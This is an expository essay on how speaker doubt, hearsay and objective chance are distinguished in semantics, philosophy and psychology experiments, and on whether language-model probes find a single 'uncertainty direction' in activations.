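# Speaker doubt, hearsay and objective chance in uncertain sentences, and how language models represent them

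## Three kinds of uncertain sentence, and what a direction in a model is

English speakers have a small stock of words for saying that something is less than certain: *may*, *might*, *probably*, *apparently*, *reportedly*. Linguists have long studied what these words mean. More recently, researchers on language models, the programs behind chatbots, have begun to look inside those programs for whatever corresponds to the uncertainty of a sentence, and some of them report that a single "direction" carries it. The difficulty is that the words serve for situations with little in common. Take these:

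- The parcel might be in the hall.
- Reportedly, the parcel is in the hall.
- The die may land six.

In the first sentence, the parcel is either in the hall or somewhere else. The speaker has not looked, but could find out by walking to the hall. This is *speaker doubt*, uncertainty that comes only from the speaker not knowing a fixed fact.

The second speaker is passing on *hearsay*, a claim she got from somebody else. The word *reportedly* leaves open how much of it she believes. Checking the report means finding out whether the neighbour really said so and was in a position to know. The claim about the parcel could be true even if the source is unreliable, so somebody may still have to walk to the hall to check.

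The third kind of uncertainty is *objective chance*, which the engineering literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. Nobody can look up the result of a die throw before it happens, and even a person who knew everything relevant about a fair die would give six one chance in six (leaving aside whether a perfect physics could predict the throw). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the example of a fair coin, where no further context or training data would let a model predict heads with better than 50% accuracy.

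Uncertainty about a single event can change from chance to doubt. Before a die is thrown, the probability of a six is one in six. Once the die has landed under a cup, the probability is still one in six for someone who hasn't seen it, but the result is now fixed and lifting the cup would reveal it.

*May* fits all of these cases. A speaker who has not looked can say "The parcel may be in the hall", and so can one whose only evidence is the neighbour's phone call, though the listener cannot tell from *may* that there was a call. The die sentence already uses *may*. The word can also give permission without expressing uncertainty, as in "You may leave the parcel in the hall".

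### Modals, evidentials and the core proposition

*May* is a modal, a word that relates a claim to a set of possibilities instead of simply asserting it. Kai von Fintel's encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* gives the standard account, in which "Sandy might be home" means that Sandy is home in at least one of the possibilities, and "Sandy must be home" means that Sandy is home in all of them. Without the modal, the claim is "Sandy is home", which is the *core proposition* (semanticists call it the prejacent).

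Modals differ in *force*, or strength. In *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!*, von Fintel and Gillies (2010) present a scale that runs from "It must be raining" through "almost certainly" and "presumably" down to "It might be raining". Modals also differ in *sense*, the kind of possibility at issue. Someone who sees wet umbrellas come through the door can say that it has to be raining, which is a conclusion from evidence. Hospital visitors have to leave by six, which is a rule. A person with a tickling nose has to sneeze because of the tickle. Linguists use *epistemic* for the first sense, which concerns what is possible or necessary given what someone knows.

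According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), English modals mostly fix the force and leave the sense to context. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) give the example "Alex must be at school", which a parent can say as a rule about attendance or as a deduction from an empty bedroom. They also cite earlier corpus counts for *may*. In mostly written American English, 83% of its uses are epistemic and 17% are "root" uses, the linguists' term for permission, obligation and ability. In recorded play sessions between mothers and two-year-olds, 56% are root uses and 44% are epistemic. Anyone who collects uncertain sentences by searching for *may* will therefore also collect many that express no uncertainty. The two-way split also has no obvious place for sentences about how a die may land. The die is neither permitted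 nor obliged to land a certain way, and semanticists and philosophers have written a good deal about whether this *may* is epistemic.

*Reportedly* is an *evidential*, a word that shows how the speaker got the information. Some languages build this into their grammar. English mostly relies on adverbs and phrases such as *apparently* or *I've heard that*, and German can use a modal verb, as in "Kim soll einen neuen Job angeboten bekommen haben" (Kim has supposedly been offered a new job).

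Evidentials differ from weak modals because they mark the speaker's evidence rather than the speaker's commitment. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) adopts a distinction from linguistic typology between evidence, which can be direct, inferred or reported, and commitment, which is how strongly the speaker endorses the core proposition. A speaker can pass on a report and fully believe it, or infer something and be only weakly committed to it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a test set for models. It classifies "I've heard that London is the capital of France" under evidentiality and "The capital of France might be London" under strength of stance, and it allows one sentence to carry both labels. Doubt and hearsay can therefore occur together,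 so labels that treat them as mutually exclusive are wrong for some sentences.

Reported wording by itself affects models too. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) introduced the same new sentence either as something the model had learned or with "Someone said that", then asked the model for the probability of a related hypothesis. In 13 of 15 model configurations, the reported version moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less.

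Both linguistic typologies leave out chance. Li and colleagues explicitly distinguish linguistic uncertainty from the two kinds that engineers use, epistemic (ignorance) and aleatoric (chance). The linguistic typologies separate doubt from hearsay, but neither they nor the engineers' scheme covers doubt, hearsay and chance together.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand, called the token's *activation*. We can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and then check whether the points for uncertain sentences lie apart from the points for certain ones.

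To test what a model represents, researchers usually use a *probe*. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes a linear probe as a simple classifier trained on activations from one layer while the model stays frozen. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability for each class. With two classes, the weights define a *direction* in the activation space, and the classification depends only on how far along that direction a point lies.

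A direction can also come from plain averaging, with no training at all. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this for true and false statements. For uncertain and certain sentences the recipe would read

*d* = μ(uncertain) − μ(certain),

where μ is the average activation of a class. This is the *difference in means*. To use it as a probe, one takes the product *d* · *h* for a new activation *h* (multiply the matching numbers and add) and checks on which side of the halfway point between the two averages the result falls.

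Suppose, to make it drawable, that an activation had only two numbers, and that a model gave these to six sentences:

| Sentences | Activations | Average | First number | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 0), (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Doubt | (5, 0), (5, 2) | (5, 1) | 5, 5 | 5, 7 |
| Chance | (1, 4), (1, 6) | (1, 5) | 1, 1 | 5, 7 |

The difference in means for doubt is (5, 1) − (1, 1) = (4, 0), so the probe depends only on the first number, and its cutoff is halfway between the means, at 3. It separates plain sentences from doubt sentences without error. But both chance sentences have a first number of 1, the same as the plain sentences, so the probe misclassifies both as certain. On plain and chance sentences together, it scores 50%, no better than guessing.

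A probe's *transfer* is how well it works on a kind of sentence it wasn't trained on. Here the doubt probe fails to transfer to the chance sentences, because the chance direction, (1, 5) − (1, 1) = (0, 4), is at a right angle to the doubt direction. If the chance sentences had been at (6, 0) and (6, 2) instead, the doubt probe would have caught both.

The last column of the table combines doubt and chance into one class labelled "uncertain". The average of this class is (3, 3), which differs from the plain average by (2, 2), so the probe in effect adds the two numbers and uses 4 as the threshold. It classifies all six sentences correctly. A researcher who saw only that score might conclude that the model has a single direction for uncertainty, even though it was constructed to keep doubt and chance on separate axes.

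Real models show such geometry with other properties. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate in one direction and those of the form "x is smaller than y" in the opposite one, while in the larger LLaMA-2-70B both separate along a common direction. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a difference-in-means probe trained on the "larger" statements and tested on the "smaller" ones had an accuracy of 0.07 in the 13B model and 0.55 in the 70B model, where guessing gives 0.50. A score of 0.07 means that the probe found a real difference but got the labels the wrong way round almost every time. A classifier trained on the wording alone, with no access to the model, scored 0.00 on the same test. The wording might therefore account for most of what the "truth" probe picked up in the smaller model.

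### Whose uncertainty

Everything so far concerns uncertainty that a text expresses. A model also has its own uncertainty, which is how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question many times. The two are easy to confuse, but a model can represent a speaker's doubt correctly without being uncertain itself. For example, given the sentence "Maria thinks Lima might be the capital of Peru", a model can consistently answer both that Lima is the capital and that Maria is unsure.

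Language models' estimates of a speaker's confidence depend partly on whether the statement is true. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked models how probable a named speaker took a statement to be, given a phrase such as "believes it is likely that". The right answer depends only on the speaker. Yet across the six models that agreed best with people, the average estimate was 7.0 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. People showed a much smaller gap.

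Models can also show the reverse mismatch, giving different answers to the same question when sampled repeatedly but stating each as plain fact. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared how hedged a model's answers sound with how much their meaning varies over repeated sampling. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions, 0.38 on a second and 0.05 on a third.

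Ji and colleagues also produced one of the best-known "uncertainty directions". They took the questions that a model answered with the most and the least hedging, averaged the activations at the last token of the questions in each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction concerns how the model is about to phrase its own answer. It may or may not also respond when the model reads somebody else's *might*.

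### What the labels "certain" and "uncertain" can mix

Ji and colleagues found closely similar directions for the three trivia sets in the middle and later layers, which is good evidence that a direction found on one trivia set transfers to another. But trivia questions have settled answers, so the sets tested only uncertainty that comes from not knowing a fact, not hearsay or chance events such as a throw of dice.

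*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) has a cleaner contrast with the same limit. In its stories, a pencil is in one of three boxes. Either two boxes are ruled out, so that the pencil *is* in the third, or only one is, so that it *might* be. The two versions differ by one premise. The pencil is already somewhere in every story, so this tests doubt. A further test used questions such as whether someone could chop a carrot using a sword, which concern what is plausible, not the odds of a random process.

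Other sets mix the kinds. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts hedges with a word list that includes both *seem* and *appear*, which it classes as evidential, and *might*, *may* and *perhaps*. Readers cannot tell from the total whether a writer was drawing on indirect evidence or did not know.

The 3,114 pairs used for probing in *Mapping Clinical Doubt* (Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh, 2025) also differ in more than uncertainty. In the printed example, governments and technology companies either *must* or *might* do more to protect privacy. This *must* states a duty, so replacing it with *might* removes an obligation as well as adding uncertainty. The two members of a pair differ only in the final answer letter, A for *must* and B for *might*, and the activations come from that token. Unless the order of the options varies across the set, a probe could separate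 the classes by the letter.

That last problem is general. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that a probe may pick up any property that correlates with the label in its training data. The wording of a statement often reveals little about whether it is true. *How High Is 0.6?* found that classifiers using only the words performed close to guessing on most of the truth datasets it checked. The problem is worse for uncertainty, because the marker is itself a word. If every uncertain sentence contains *might* and no certain one does, a program that searches for *might* gets a perfect score.

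This undermines the transfer test whether the probe succeeds or fails. If a probe trained on "The parcel may be in the hall" also works on "The die may land six", it could be responding to the word *may*. If it fails on "Reportedly, the parcel is in the hall", the cause could be the absence of *may*, so the failure would be weak evidence about whether the model treats hearsay and doubt alike.

Speaker doubt, hearsay and objective chance may share one direction in a model's activations, or each may have its own. To find out which, we first need sets of sentences that keep the same words while the source of the uncertainty changes. We could start with "The die may show a six", which is about chance before the throw and about doubt once the die lies under the cup.

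## How semantics and philosophy tell doubt, report and chance apart

"The die may show a six" can express chance before the throw and doubt after it, so the difference must come from something the sentence leaves unsaid. Most semanticists follow Angelika Kratzer's account, developed in papers from 1977 onwards, in which the unsaid part is a set of premises that the speaker relies on when using a modal such as "may" or "must". The relevant possibilities are the possible worlds (complete ways things could be) where all those premises are true. "May p" requires p to be true in at least one of these worlds, and "must p" requires it to be true in all of them.

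Boylan, in *What the Future 'Might' Brings*, gives a formula for *might* that, slightly simplified, reads

"might φ" is true at world *w* and time *t* if and only if φ is true at some world *w*′ in ⋂B(*w*, *t*).

B(*w*, *t*) is the set of premises, which semanticists call the modal base, and ⋂B(*w*, *t*) is the set of worlds where all of them hold. Suppose a house has a kitchen, a hall and a study, and the speaker knows that the parcel is indoors but not in the kitchen. The parcel is in the hall in some of the worlds that fit her premises and in the study in the others, so "The parcel might be in the hall" is true. If she then finds it in the study, her premises rule out the hall worlds and the sentence is false.

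Kratzer derives several senses of one modal word by changing the premises. The modal is epistemic when the premises are about what somebody knows, and circumstantial when they are about the relevant facts, whether or not anybody knows them. If a die under a cup has landed on two, "The die may show a six" is true on the epistemic reading, because the players' knowledge is compatible with all six faces, but false on the circumstantial reading, because the relevant facts include the two. Before the throw of a fair die both readings are true, which is why it's so hard to tell which one a speaker means. Before a throw, only one reading is true only in odd cases, for example when the players haven't noticed a hidden weight that makes the die land on two every time. A six is then compatible with what they know but impossible given the weight.

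Grammar narrows the choice a little. Thomas, in *Circumstantial modality and the diversity condition*, cites Cleo Condoravdi's observation that "Anna might be sick" is about now, because being sick is a state, while "Anna might win the game" is about the future, because winning is an event. The parcel sentence describes a state and the die sentence an event, so they differ in their verbs as well as in the source of uncertainty. "Show" is useful because it can describe either a state or an event. Some states cannot change. Maché (2021), in *Constraining the Identification of Epistemic Judges Across Different Syntactic Categories*, gives the example "He might be his brother", which can only be epistemic because no process will decide whether two men are brothers.

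The simple version of the analysis fails when the premises conflict. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, John has broken the law and somebody says what must happen now. No world contains John's offence and also conforms fully to the law, so the set of worlds is empty and every "must" sentence is trivially true. Kratzer addresses this by adding a second set of premises that ranks the worlds, so that "must" concerns only the best-ranked ones. According to *Modality and Language*, the ranking for epistemic modals, if there is one, is based on plausibility or the normal course of events.

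None of this assigns probabilities. "The die may land six" is true whether a six has one chance in six or one in a million. Daniel Lassiter has proposed a probabilistic alternative. As Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) summarise it in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, "might φ" requires φ to have a non-trivial probability, and "must φ" requires its probability to be close to the maximum. This leaves open whether the probability measures somebody's degree of belief or a feature of the die.

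### Chance at a time

Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*. The standard text on how credence relates to chance is Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). Lewis argues that science needs both concepts and that neither can replace the other.

For Lewis, chance is a function that takes a proposition, a time and a world and gives a number between 0 and 1. He illustrates the role of time with a labyrinth. You go in at 11:00 and toss a coin at every branch. Your chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78% at 11:45 after some good ones. You arrive at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. As Lewis puts it, "What's past is no longer chancy." So once a die has landed under a cup, its chance of showing a six is 0 or 1, even though the players' credence is still one in six.

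Lewis connects the two with what he calls the Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x.

Here A is an outcome, such as heads, and X is the proposition that the chance of A at some time *t* equals x. E is any further evidence that is *admissible* at *t*, which roughly means that it bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. C is a reasonable initial credence function, a set of degrees of belief that somebody could sensibly hold before getting any evidence. So a person who is certain that the chance of heads is 50%, and has no inadmissible evidence, should believe in heads to degree 50%.

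He motivates the principle with the example of a coin that will be tossed at noon. You are sure that the coin is fair, so your credence in heads should be 50%. You then learn that it came up heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but you remain sure that the chance this time is 50%. Your credence should still be 50%, because past tosses matter only as evidence about the chance. That afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads. Your credence should now be close to 100%, even though you are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%.

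The principle explains why known chances produce doubt. Someone who knows that a fair die is about to be rolled can't be sure of the result, and her credence in a six should be one in six. Doubt doesn't imply chance, since a speaker can be half sure that a parcel is in the hall when its location is long settled. Both are present in Lewis's last question, where you give 27% credence to the chance of heads being 50%, 22% to its being 35%, and 51% to its being 80%. Your credence in heads should then be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62. Part of that uncertainty comes from not knowing the coin, and inspecting it could remove that part. The rest, which Lewis calls *resilient*, would remain after any inspection before the toss. A sentence such as "The coin will probably land heads" doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is of each kind.

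Lewis relies heavily on the term "admissible" but doesn't define it. As Schwarz points out in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, evidence that already includes "not heads" forces the credence in heads to zero whatever the chance was, so Lewis needs the restriction. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, objects that philosophers don't agree on what counts as admissible, and that Lewis's theory is incompatible with the chances of statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. Neither objection much affects ordinary sentences about coins and dice, where everybody can distinguish examining the coin before the toss from seeing the result.

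### What a report commits the speaker to

Lewis's witness is an example of hearsay, the third kind of uncertainty. If the witness reports nine tosses in ten correctly and says that a fair coin landed heads, the listener's credence in heads should rise from 50% to 90%. But someone who passes this on by saying "Reportedly, the coin landed heads" may have a credence of 90%, or 50%, or zero if she has seen it land tails.

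Linguists disagree about whether words and endings that mark a statement as a report are a kind of modal. In *Evidentiality* (2004), Alexandra Aikhenvald argues that source of information is its own grammatical category, separate from how certain the speaker is.

Martina Faller's 2002 dissertation on Cuzco Quechua, a language of southern Peru, contains the best-known evidence for keeping the two apart. The language marks reports with the ending *-si*. In one of Faller's examples, a speaker uses it to say that some people left her a lot of money, then says that they left her not one cent. This isn't a contradiction in Quechua. Faller argues that a speaker who uses *-si* presents the claim without asserting it, so she can deny it without retracting anything.

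St'át'imcets, a Salish language of British Columbia, also has a marker for reports, *ku7*, but Lisa Matthewson, Henry Davis and Hotze Rullmann (2007) found that it behaves differently. They tested it with a similar story, in which an employer claims to have paid the speaker, who knows that no payment came. The sentence with *ku7* was unacceptable. They therefore analyse *ku7* as an epistemic modal whose worlds are those compatible with evidence that includes a report. On this analysis, hearsay provides one more possible set of premises in Kratzer's theory.

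Both analyses can be right, each for its own language. Together they rule out a general rule that a hearsay marker commits the speaker to the claim, or that it leaves her uncommitted. English *reportedly* seems to work like the Quechua marker, since "Reportedly the parcel is in the hall, but I know it isn't" sounds fine. Word class doesn't settle the matter either, since the German modal verb *sollen* can mark a report.

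### Whether *must* is weak

*Must* raises the same problem in reverse, since it looks like a word for strength but carries information about evidence. Compare two answers to someone who has lost her keys: "They are in the kitchen drawer" and "They must be in the kitchen drawer." By Kratzer's simple rule, the second is at least as strong as the first, because it requires the keys to be in the drawer in every world compatible with what the speaker knows, and the actual world is one of them. Yet most people would rather hear the first. Lauri Karttunen noticed this in 1972 and concluded that *must* is the weaker claim. Lassiter's *The weakness of must* quotes his view that "John must have left" implies that "it is not yet an established fact that John has left."

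Kratzer's ranking of worlds can make "must p" weaker than p. If "must p" requires only that p hold in the most normal worlds, it can be true when p is false, because the actual world may not be one of those worlds.

Von Fintel and Gillies think this confuses weakness with indirectness. Someone looking out at pouring rain can't naturally say "It must be raining", but someone who sees people come in with wet umbrellas can. That shows only that *must* signals an inference, and an inference can be conclusive. In one of their cases, Chris is certain that her ball is in box A, B or C. She rules out A and B and says "So, it must be in C", which is not a weak claim. They also note that "It must be raining but perhaps it isn't raining" sounds like a contradiction, although a weak *must* would allow the *perhaps*. And in a town where a film crew has been setting up rain machines, someone who slightly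 doubts that the wet umbrellas mean rain would say that it is *probably* raining, not that it *must* be.

The dispute continues. Goodhue, in *Must φ is felicitous only if φ is not known*, argues that what *must* requires is that the speaker not know the claim, and that this favours a weak meaning after all. Von Fintel and Gillies (2021), in *Still going strong*, hold to a strong *must* that presupposes indirect evidence. The *perhaps* sentence seems to me the hardest fact for the weak view, 

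but whoever is right, all parties agree that *must* is out of place when the speaker is looking at the rain. A pair such as "It is raining" and "It must be raining" therefore differs in the speaker's evidence, and perhaps not in certainty at all.

*Must* goes with inferences but not with reports, although both are indirect evidence. Von Fintel and Gillies place it in a taxonomy by Thomas Willett (1988), which divides evidence into direct and indirect, and indirect evidence into reports and inferences. They credit Frank Jackson with the observation that a person who has read the date in a book wouldn't say "The Battle of Hastings must have been fought in 1066."

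Kasper Boye's 2012 scheme, from which Li and colleagues take their split between evidence and commitment, can accommodate all of this. Boye calls evidence "epistemic justification" and commitment "epistemic support", and divides support into full, partial and neutral. "It must be raining" then has inferential evidence, with full or partial support depending on which side of the debate is right. "Reportedly, the parcel is in the hall" has reportive evidence and unspecified support. "The parcel might be in the hall" has neutral support and unspecified evidence, and so does "The die may land six", because the scheme leaves out chance.

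### Four tests

Semanticists usually settle such questions by testing whether a sentence still makes sense in a new setting. The table applies this test to the three example sentences, with the die still in the player's hand. The verdicts are intuitions about English, and other speakers may disagree with some of them.

| Test | The parcel might be in the hall | Reportedly, the parcel is in the hall | The die may land six |
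|---|---|---|---|
| Add "but I know it is false" | Contradictory | Fine | Odd |
| Put after "Suppose it is false and" | Incoherent | Fine | Odd with *may*, fine with "has a one-in-six chance" |
| Hearer replies "No" | Natural if the hearer has looked | Natural, but can deny either the claim or the report | Natural only if something rules a six out |
| Restate in the past, outcome known to be otherwise | Fine | Fine | Fine |

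Only *reportedly* passes the first test. According to Maché, *might* fails because a claim under an epistemic modal can't be part of what the speaker knows. The die sentence also fails, but perhaps only because nobody is in a position to know how a fair die will land. A time traveller who had seen the throw could sensibly say, "It has a one-in-six chance of landing six, but I know it won't."

The test with *suppose* comes from Seth Yalcin (2007). "It's raining but I don't know it" is odd to assert, although it could easily be true. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts something presents herself as knowing it. Nobody asserts anything under *suppose*, and "Suppose it's raining and you don't know it" is fine, as this explanation predicts. But "Suppose it's raining and it might not be raining" is still bad, so the clash with *might* can't come merely from the act of asserting. This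 example is also a problem for any theory on which "it might not be raining" simply means that the speaker doesn't know that it is.

The same test separates doubt from chance most clearly, provided the sentence states the chance explicitly. "Suppose the die will land two, and it has a one-in-six chance of landing six" is coherent, because an outcome can fail to happen whether it was likely or unlikely. "Suppose the die will land two, and it may land six" is much worse. So the *may* in the die sentence behaves like the *might* in the parcel sentence, even though a die roll is a matter of chance.

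The way a hearer denies a sentence shows what they take the speaker to have claimed. In an example from von Fintel and Gillies, Alex says that it might be raining, and Billy opens the curtains and tells her she was wrong. Alex can protest that she only said it *might* be. She couldn't say "I only said it must be raining", and von Fintel and Gillies use this as another argument that *must* is strong. A hearer can deny a sentence with *reportedly* in two ways. "No, it's in the study" rejects what was reported without faulting the speaker, while "No, nobody said that" faults her for claiming there was a report. Someone who objects that the die has no six on it is disputing the set-up.

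It is less clear whose knowledge a *might* sentence concerns. Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson imagine a television reporter who says of a missing celebrity, Professor Granger, "She might be in Prague", and explains that no one there knows where she is. If the sentence is about the reporter's knowledge, it is true, but Granger, who is watching, is unlikely to agree that she might be in Prague. These philosophers favour relativist theories, on which the sentence's truth depends on the context in which somebody evaluates it, so it can be true for the reporter and false for Granger. If such a theory is right, a hearer's "No" is poor evidence about what the speaker knew.

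Putting the sentences in the past tense doesn't by itself tell doubt, report and chance apart, because all three still make sense. In Boylan's example, Alice explains that she searched the bedroom yesterday "because the keys might have been in there", although she now knows they were in the living room. We can also say that the parcel was reportedly in the hall, or that the die might have landed six. Alice's sentence is true because of her earlier ignorance, the parcel sentence because of an earlier report, and the die sentence because of an earlier chance. Adding "all along" shows the difference between doubt and chance. "It might have been in the hall, but it was in the study all along" sounds natural, but "It might have landed six, but it was a two all along" doesn't, unless the die was already under the cup.

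In Boylan's second case, Alice knows on Monday that her keys are in the kitchen and that she will have forgotten by morning. On Tuesday she can correctly say "The keys might be on the nightstand." But on Monday she can't say "Tomorrow my keys might be on the nightstand." Boylan concludes that *might* depends on evidence gathered over a stretch of time, not just on what the speaker knows at one moment. Whatever the right theory, the case shows another difference between doubt and chance, since doubt can return when somebody forgets, while the result of a die roll stays settled once the die has landed.

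### Where the tests fail

The test results depend on wording at least as much as on the situation. Three of the four tests give nearly the same result for the die sentence as for the parcel sentence, and the *suppose* test separates them only when *may* is replaced with "has a one-in-six chance". Anyone who uses the tests to label sentences will have to describe the situation in the text, for instance by stating whether the die has been thrown.

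Adding "but I know it is false" to a sentence isn't a reliable test for hearsay across languages, because St'át'imcets *ku7* marks a report but fails the test. In English, *apparently* can introduce either a report or the speaker's own inference. Hearsay can also combine with chance as well as with doubt, as in "Reportedly, the die may land six."

How a theorist judges an example can also depend on the theory they hold. A reviewer pointed von Fintel and Gillies to a real example on the web in which somebody writes that a novel with certain features must be by Anne Rice, "But it isn't". They treat this as a rhetorical flourish in which the second sentence retracts the first. They may well be right, but a defender of weak *must* could count the same example as evidence for that view. A single odd-sounding sentence rarely settles a dispute, and psychologists have had to run experiments to test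 how far ordinary speakers mark the contrast between doubt and chance.

### Whether objective chance has to exist

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti would have objected to the last column of the table. His thesis was "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", meaning that there are no probabilities outside people's beliefs. For him, it doesn't matter why we can't foresee an outcome with certainty. There may be no deterministic laws, we may not know them, or we may lack precise data or the ability to do the calculations. Fowlie (2026) defends a version of de Finetti's view in *It's all in your head*, a paper about physics.

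Fowlie's example is a computer program that prints either 1 or 0. It might be computing the 10,000th binary digit of pi, or it might be using a source of randomness. A person who doesn't know how the program works is uncertain in both cases, and she seems to have no reason to treat them differently when making a single bet.

The two programs do differ, though, when they are run repeatedly. The pi program prints the same digit every time, while the random one's output varies, with 1 appearing at some long-run frequency *f*. De Finetti can accept this. According to Fowlie, if a person knows only *f* and regards the runs as exchangeable (she thinks any order of the same results is equally probable), then her probability for a 1 on the next run must equal *f*. Lewis's principle gives the same number, but de Finetti's approach does not require an objective chance for her probability to match.

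The linguistic contrast can hold even if objective chance doesn't exist. Speakers only need to distinguish a result that is already fixed from one that isn't yet, and an answer that somebody could look up from one that nobody can. De Finetti's followers can draw both distinctions. Similarly, the difference between "The sun has set" and "The sun hasn't set" doesn't depend on the sun going round the earth. Lewis did think that coin tosses involve real chance, because air resistance depends partly on the chance making and breaking of chemical bonds. For readers who doubted that anyone could be sure the chance was exactly 50%, he offered radioactive decay instead. In *Objective Chance*, Loewer describes a theory in quantum physics whose laws fix objective chances. A researcher who doubts that dice involve real chance could write sentences about atoms instead, but most speakers treat dice as chancy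 anyway.

The objection affects how to interpret a language model that represents "The parcel might be in the hall" and "The die may land six" in the same way. If Lewis is right, the model fails to distinguish two kinds of fact. If de Finetti is right, both sentences express somebody's uncertainty, and the die is just a case where nobody can resolve that uncertainty in time, so a single direction for both would be reasonable.

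## Experiments on how people mark knowable and random uncertainty

People seem to treat some uncertain matters as knowable and others as random. Psychologists call the first kind of uncertainty *epistemic* and the second *aleatory*. Fox and Ülkümen (2011) give the example of the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Whether he was inside was mainly an epistemic question, and whether the raid would succeed was mainly an aleatory one, though each involved some of both kinds. Fox and Ülkümen therefore treat knowability and randomness as separate scales, so an event can score high or low on both.

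Knowable and random uncertainty don't quite match speaker doubt and objective chance. Speaker doubt concerns a fact that is already settled, but psychologists also count a future event as knowable if somebody could predict it with enough information or skill. In this research, an event counts as random if it looks random to somebody, whether or not it is.

### Which phrase speakers choose

*Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) reports the main experiments, which compared confidence phrases, containing *sure*, *confident* or *certain*, with likelihood phrases, containing *chance*, *likely* or *probability*. "I'm 75% sure" sounds natural when talking about whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile, as does "I believe there is a 75% chance" when talking about getting at least one head in two coin tosses. Swapping the phrases makes both sentences a little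 odd.

The first study examined 965 statements from New York Times articles from 2008 and 2009 in which somebody was uncertain about a real event. Of these, 361 used a confidence word and 604 used a likelihood word. Speakers used likelihood words for 71% of future events, but only 45% of past events and 46% of present events. They also used likelihood words for 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic, compared with 51% of those based on intuition or on nothing in particular.

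The contrast between past and future comes closest to doubt against chance, and it is weaker than it looks. When Ülkümen and colleagues put all the features into one regression, present and past events were only 4 and 0.5 percentage points more likely than future ones to get a confidence word, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Having some influence over the outcome still added 43 points. The choice of phrase seems to depend more on the speaker's control and grounds than on whether the matter is settled. (The regression also included the coders' impression of whether the uncertainty lay in the speaker's mind or in the world, which may have absorbed some of the effect of timing.)

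### The rating scale

To measure how knowable or random an event seems, these researchers developed the Epistemic-Aleatory Rating Scale. Participants rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 7. An early draft of their later work, *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty*, lists all ten. Six are about knowability:

- The outcome is in principle knowable in advance.
- Determining it depends on knowledge or skill.
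- With enough information, one could know it in advance.
- Well-informed people would agree on it.
- It has been determined in advance.
- Consulting an expert would improve the prediction.

The other four are about randomness: the outcome feels unpredictable, has an element of randomness, feels determined by chance factors, and could turn out differently on similar occasions.

Only one of the ten items, "determined in advance", concerns whether the result is already fixed. A die already thrown and hidden under a cup should score high on that item, but people might well agree that chance factors determined the result too, so the scale is poor at distinguishing a throw that has happened from one that hasn't.

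Ülkümen and colleagues used the scale in their second study, with 154 students at the University of Southern California. Each student saw ten events from a pool of 20, chose between "I am __% sure that" and "I think there is a __% chance that", and filled in a number. They also rated the events on the scale, without either phrase. Some average ratings were:

| Event | Knowable | Random |
|---|---|---|
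| I will take part in this subject pool again this semester | 5.10 | 2.85 |
| It will reach 65 degrees in downtown Los Angeles next Tuesday | 5.17 | 4.86 |
| Intelligent life exists on other planets | 3.88 | 4.18 |
| I will get married by the time I am 30 | 3.15 | 5.70 |

The temperature item scores high on both scales, as one would expect if they are separate. The item about life on other planets is harder to explain. It is the only one of the 20 about something already true or false, yet the students rated it as slightly more random than knowable, perhaps because they couldn't imagine anyone finding out.

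Each extra point of knowability raised the share choosing *sure* by about 3 percentage points, and each extra point of randomness lowered it by about 2. The students also chose *sure* more often when they gave an event a higher probability. They chose *chance* for 68% of the events to which they gave a probability of 50% or less, but for only 38% of those above 50%.

In a follow-up with 40 students, those who felt more in control of their lives chose *sure* more often for events about themselves (a correlation of 0.34). For events in the wider world, the correlation was 0.20 and not statistically significant.

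### What the phrase does to hearers

Ülkümen and colleagues then showed 128 students pairs of speakers who gave the same probability in different words. In one pair, Derek is "90% sure" that Chip wore a vest sometime last week, and Lyle thinks there is "a 90% chance" of it. The students had to say which speaker saw Chip last week and which is thinking about how often Chip wears vests. Among the 105 students who never assigned both reasons to the same speaker, 92% chose Derek as the one who saw Chip, as predicted. Agreement with the prediction was much lower for some other pairs, such as two doctors giving a diagnosis (62%). The average was 7.78 predicted matches out of ten pairs, compared with 5 expected from guessing. However, the students saw both phrases side by side, which may have made them notice a difference they would miss in conversation.

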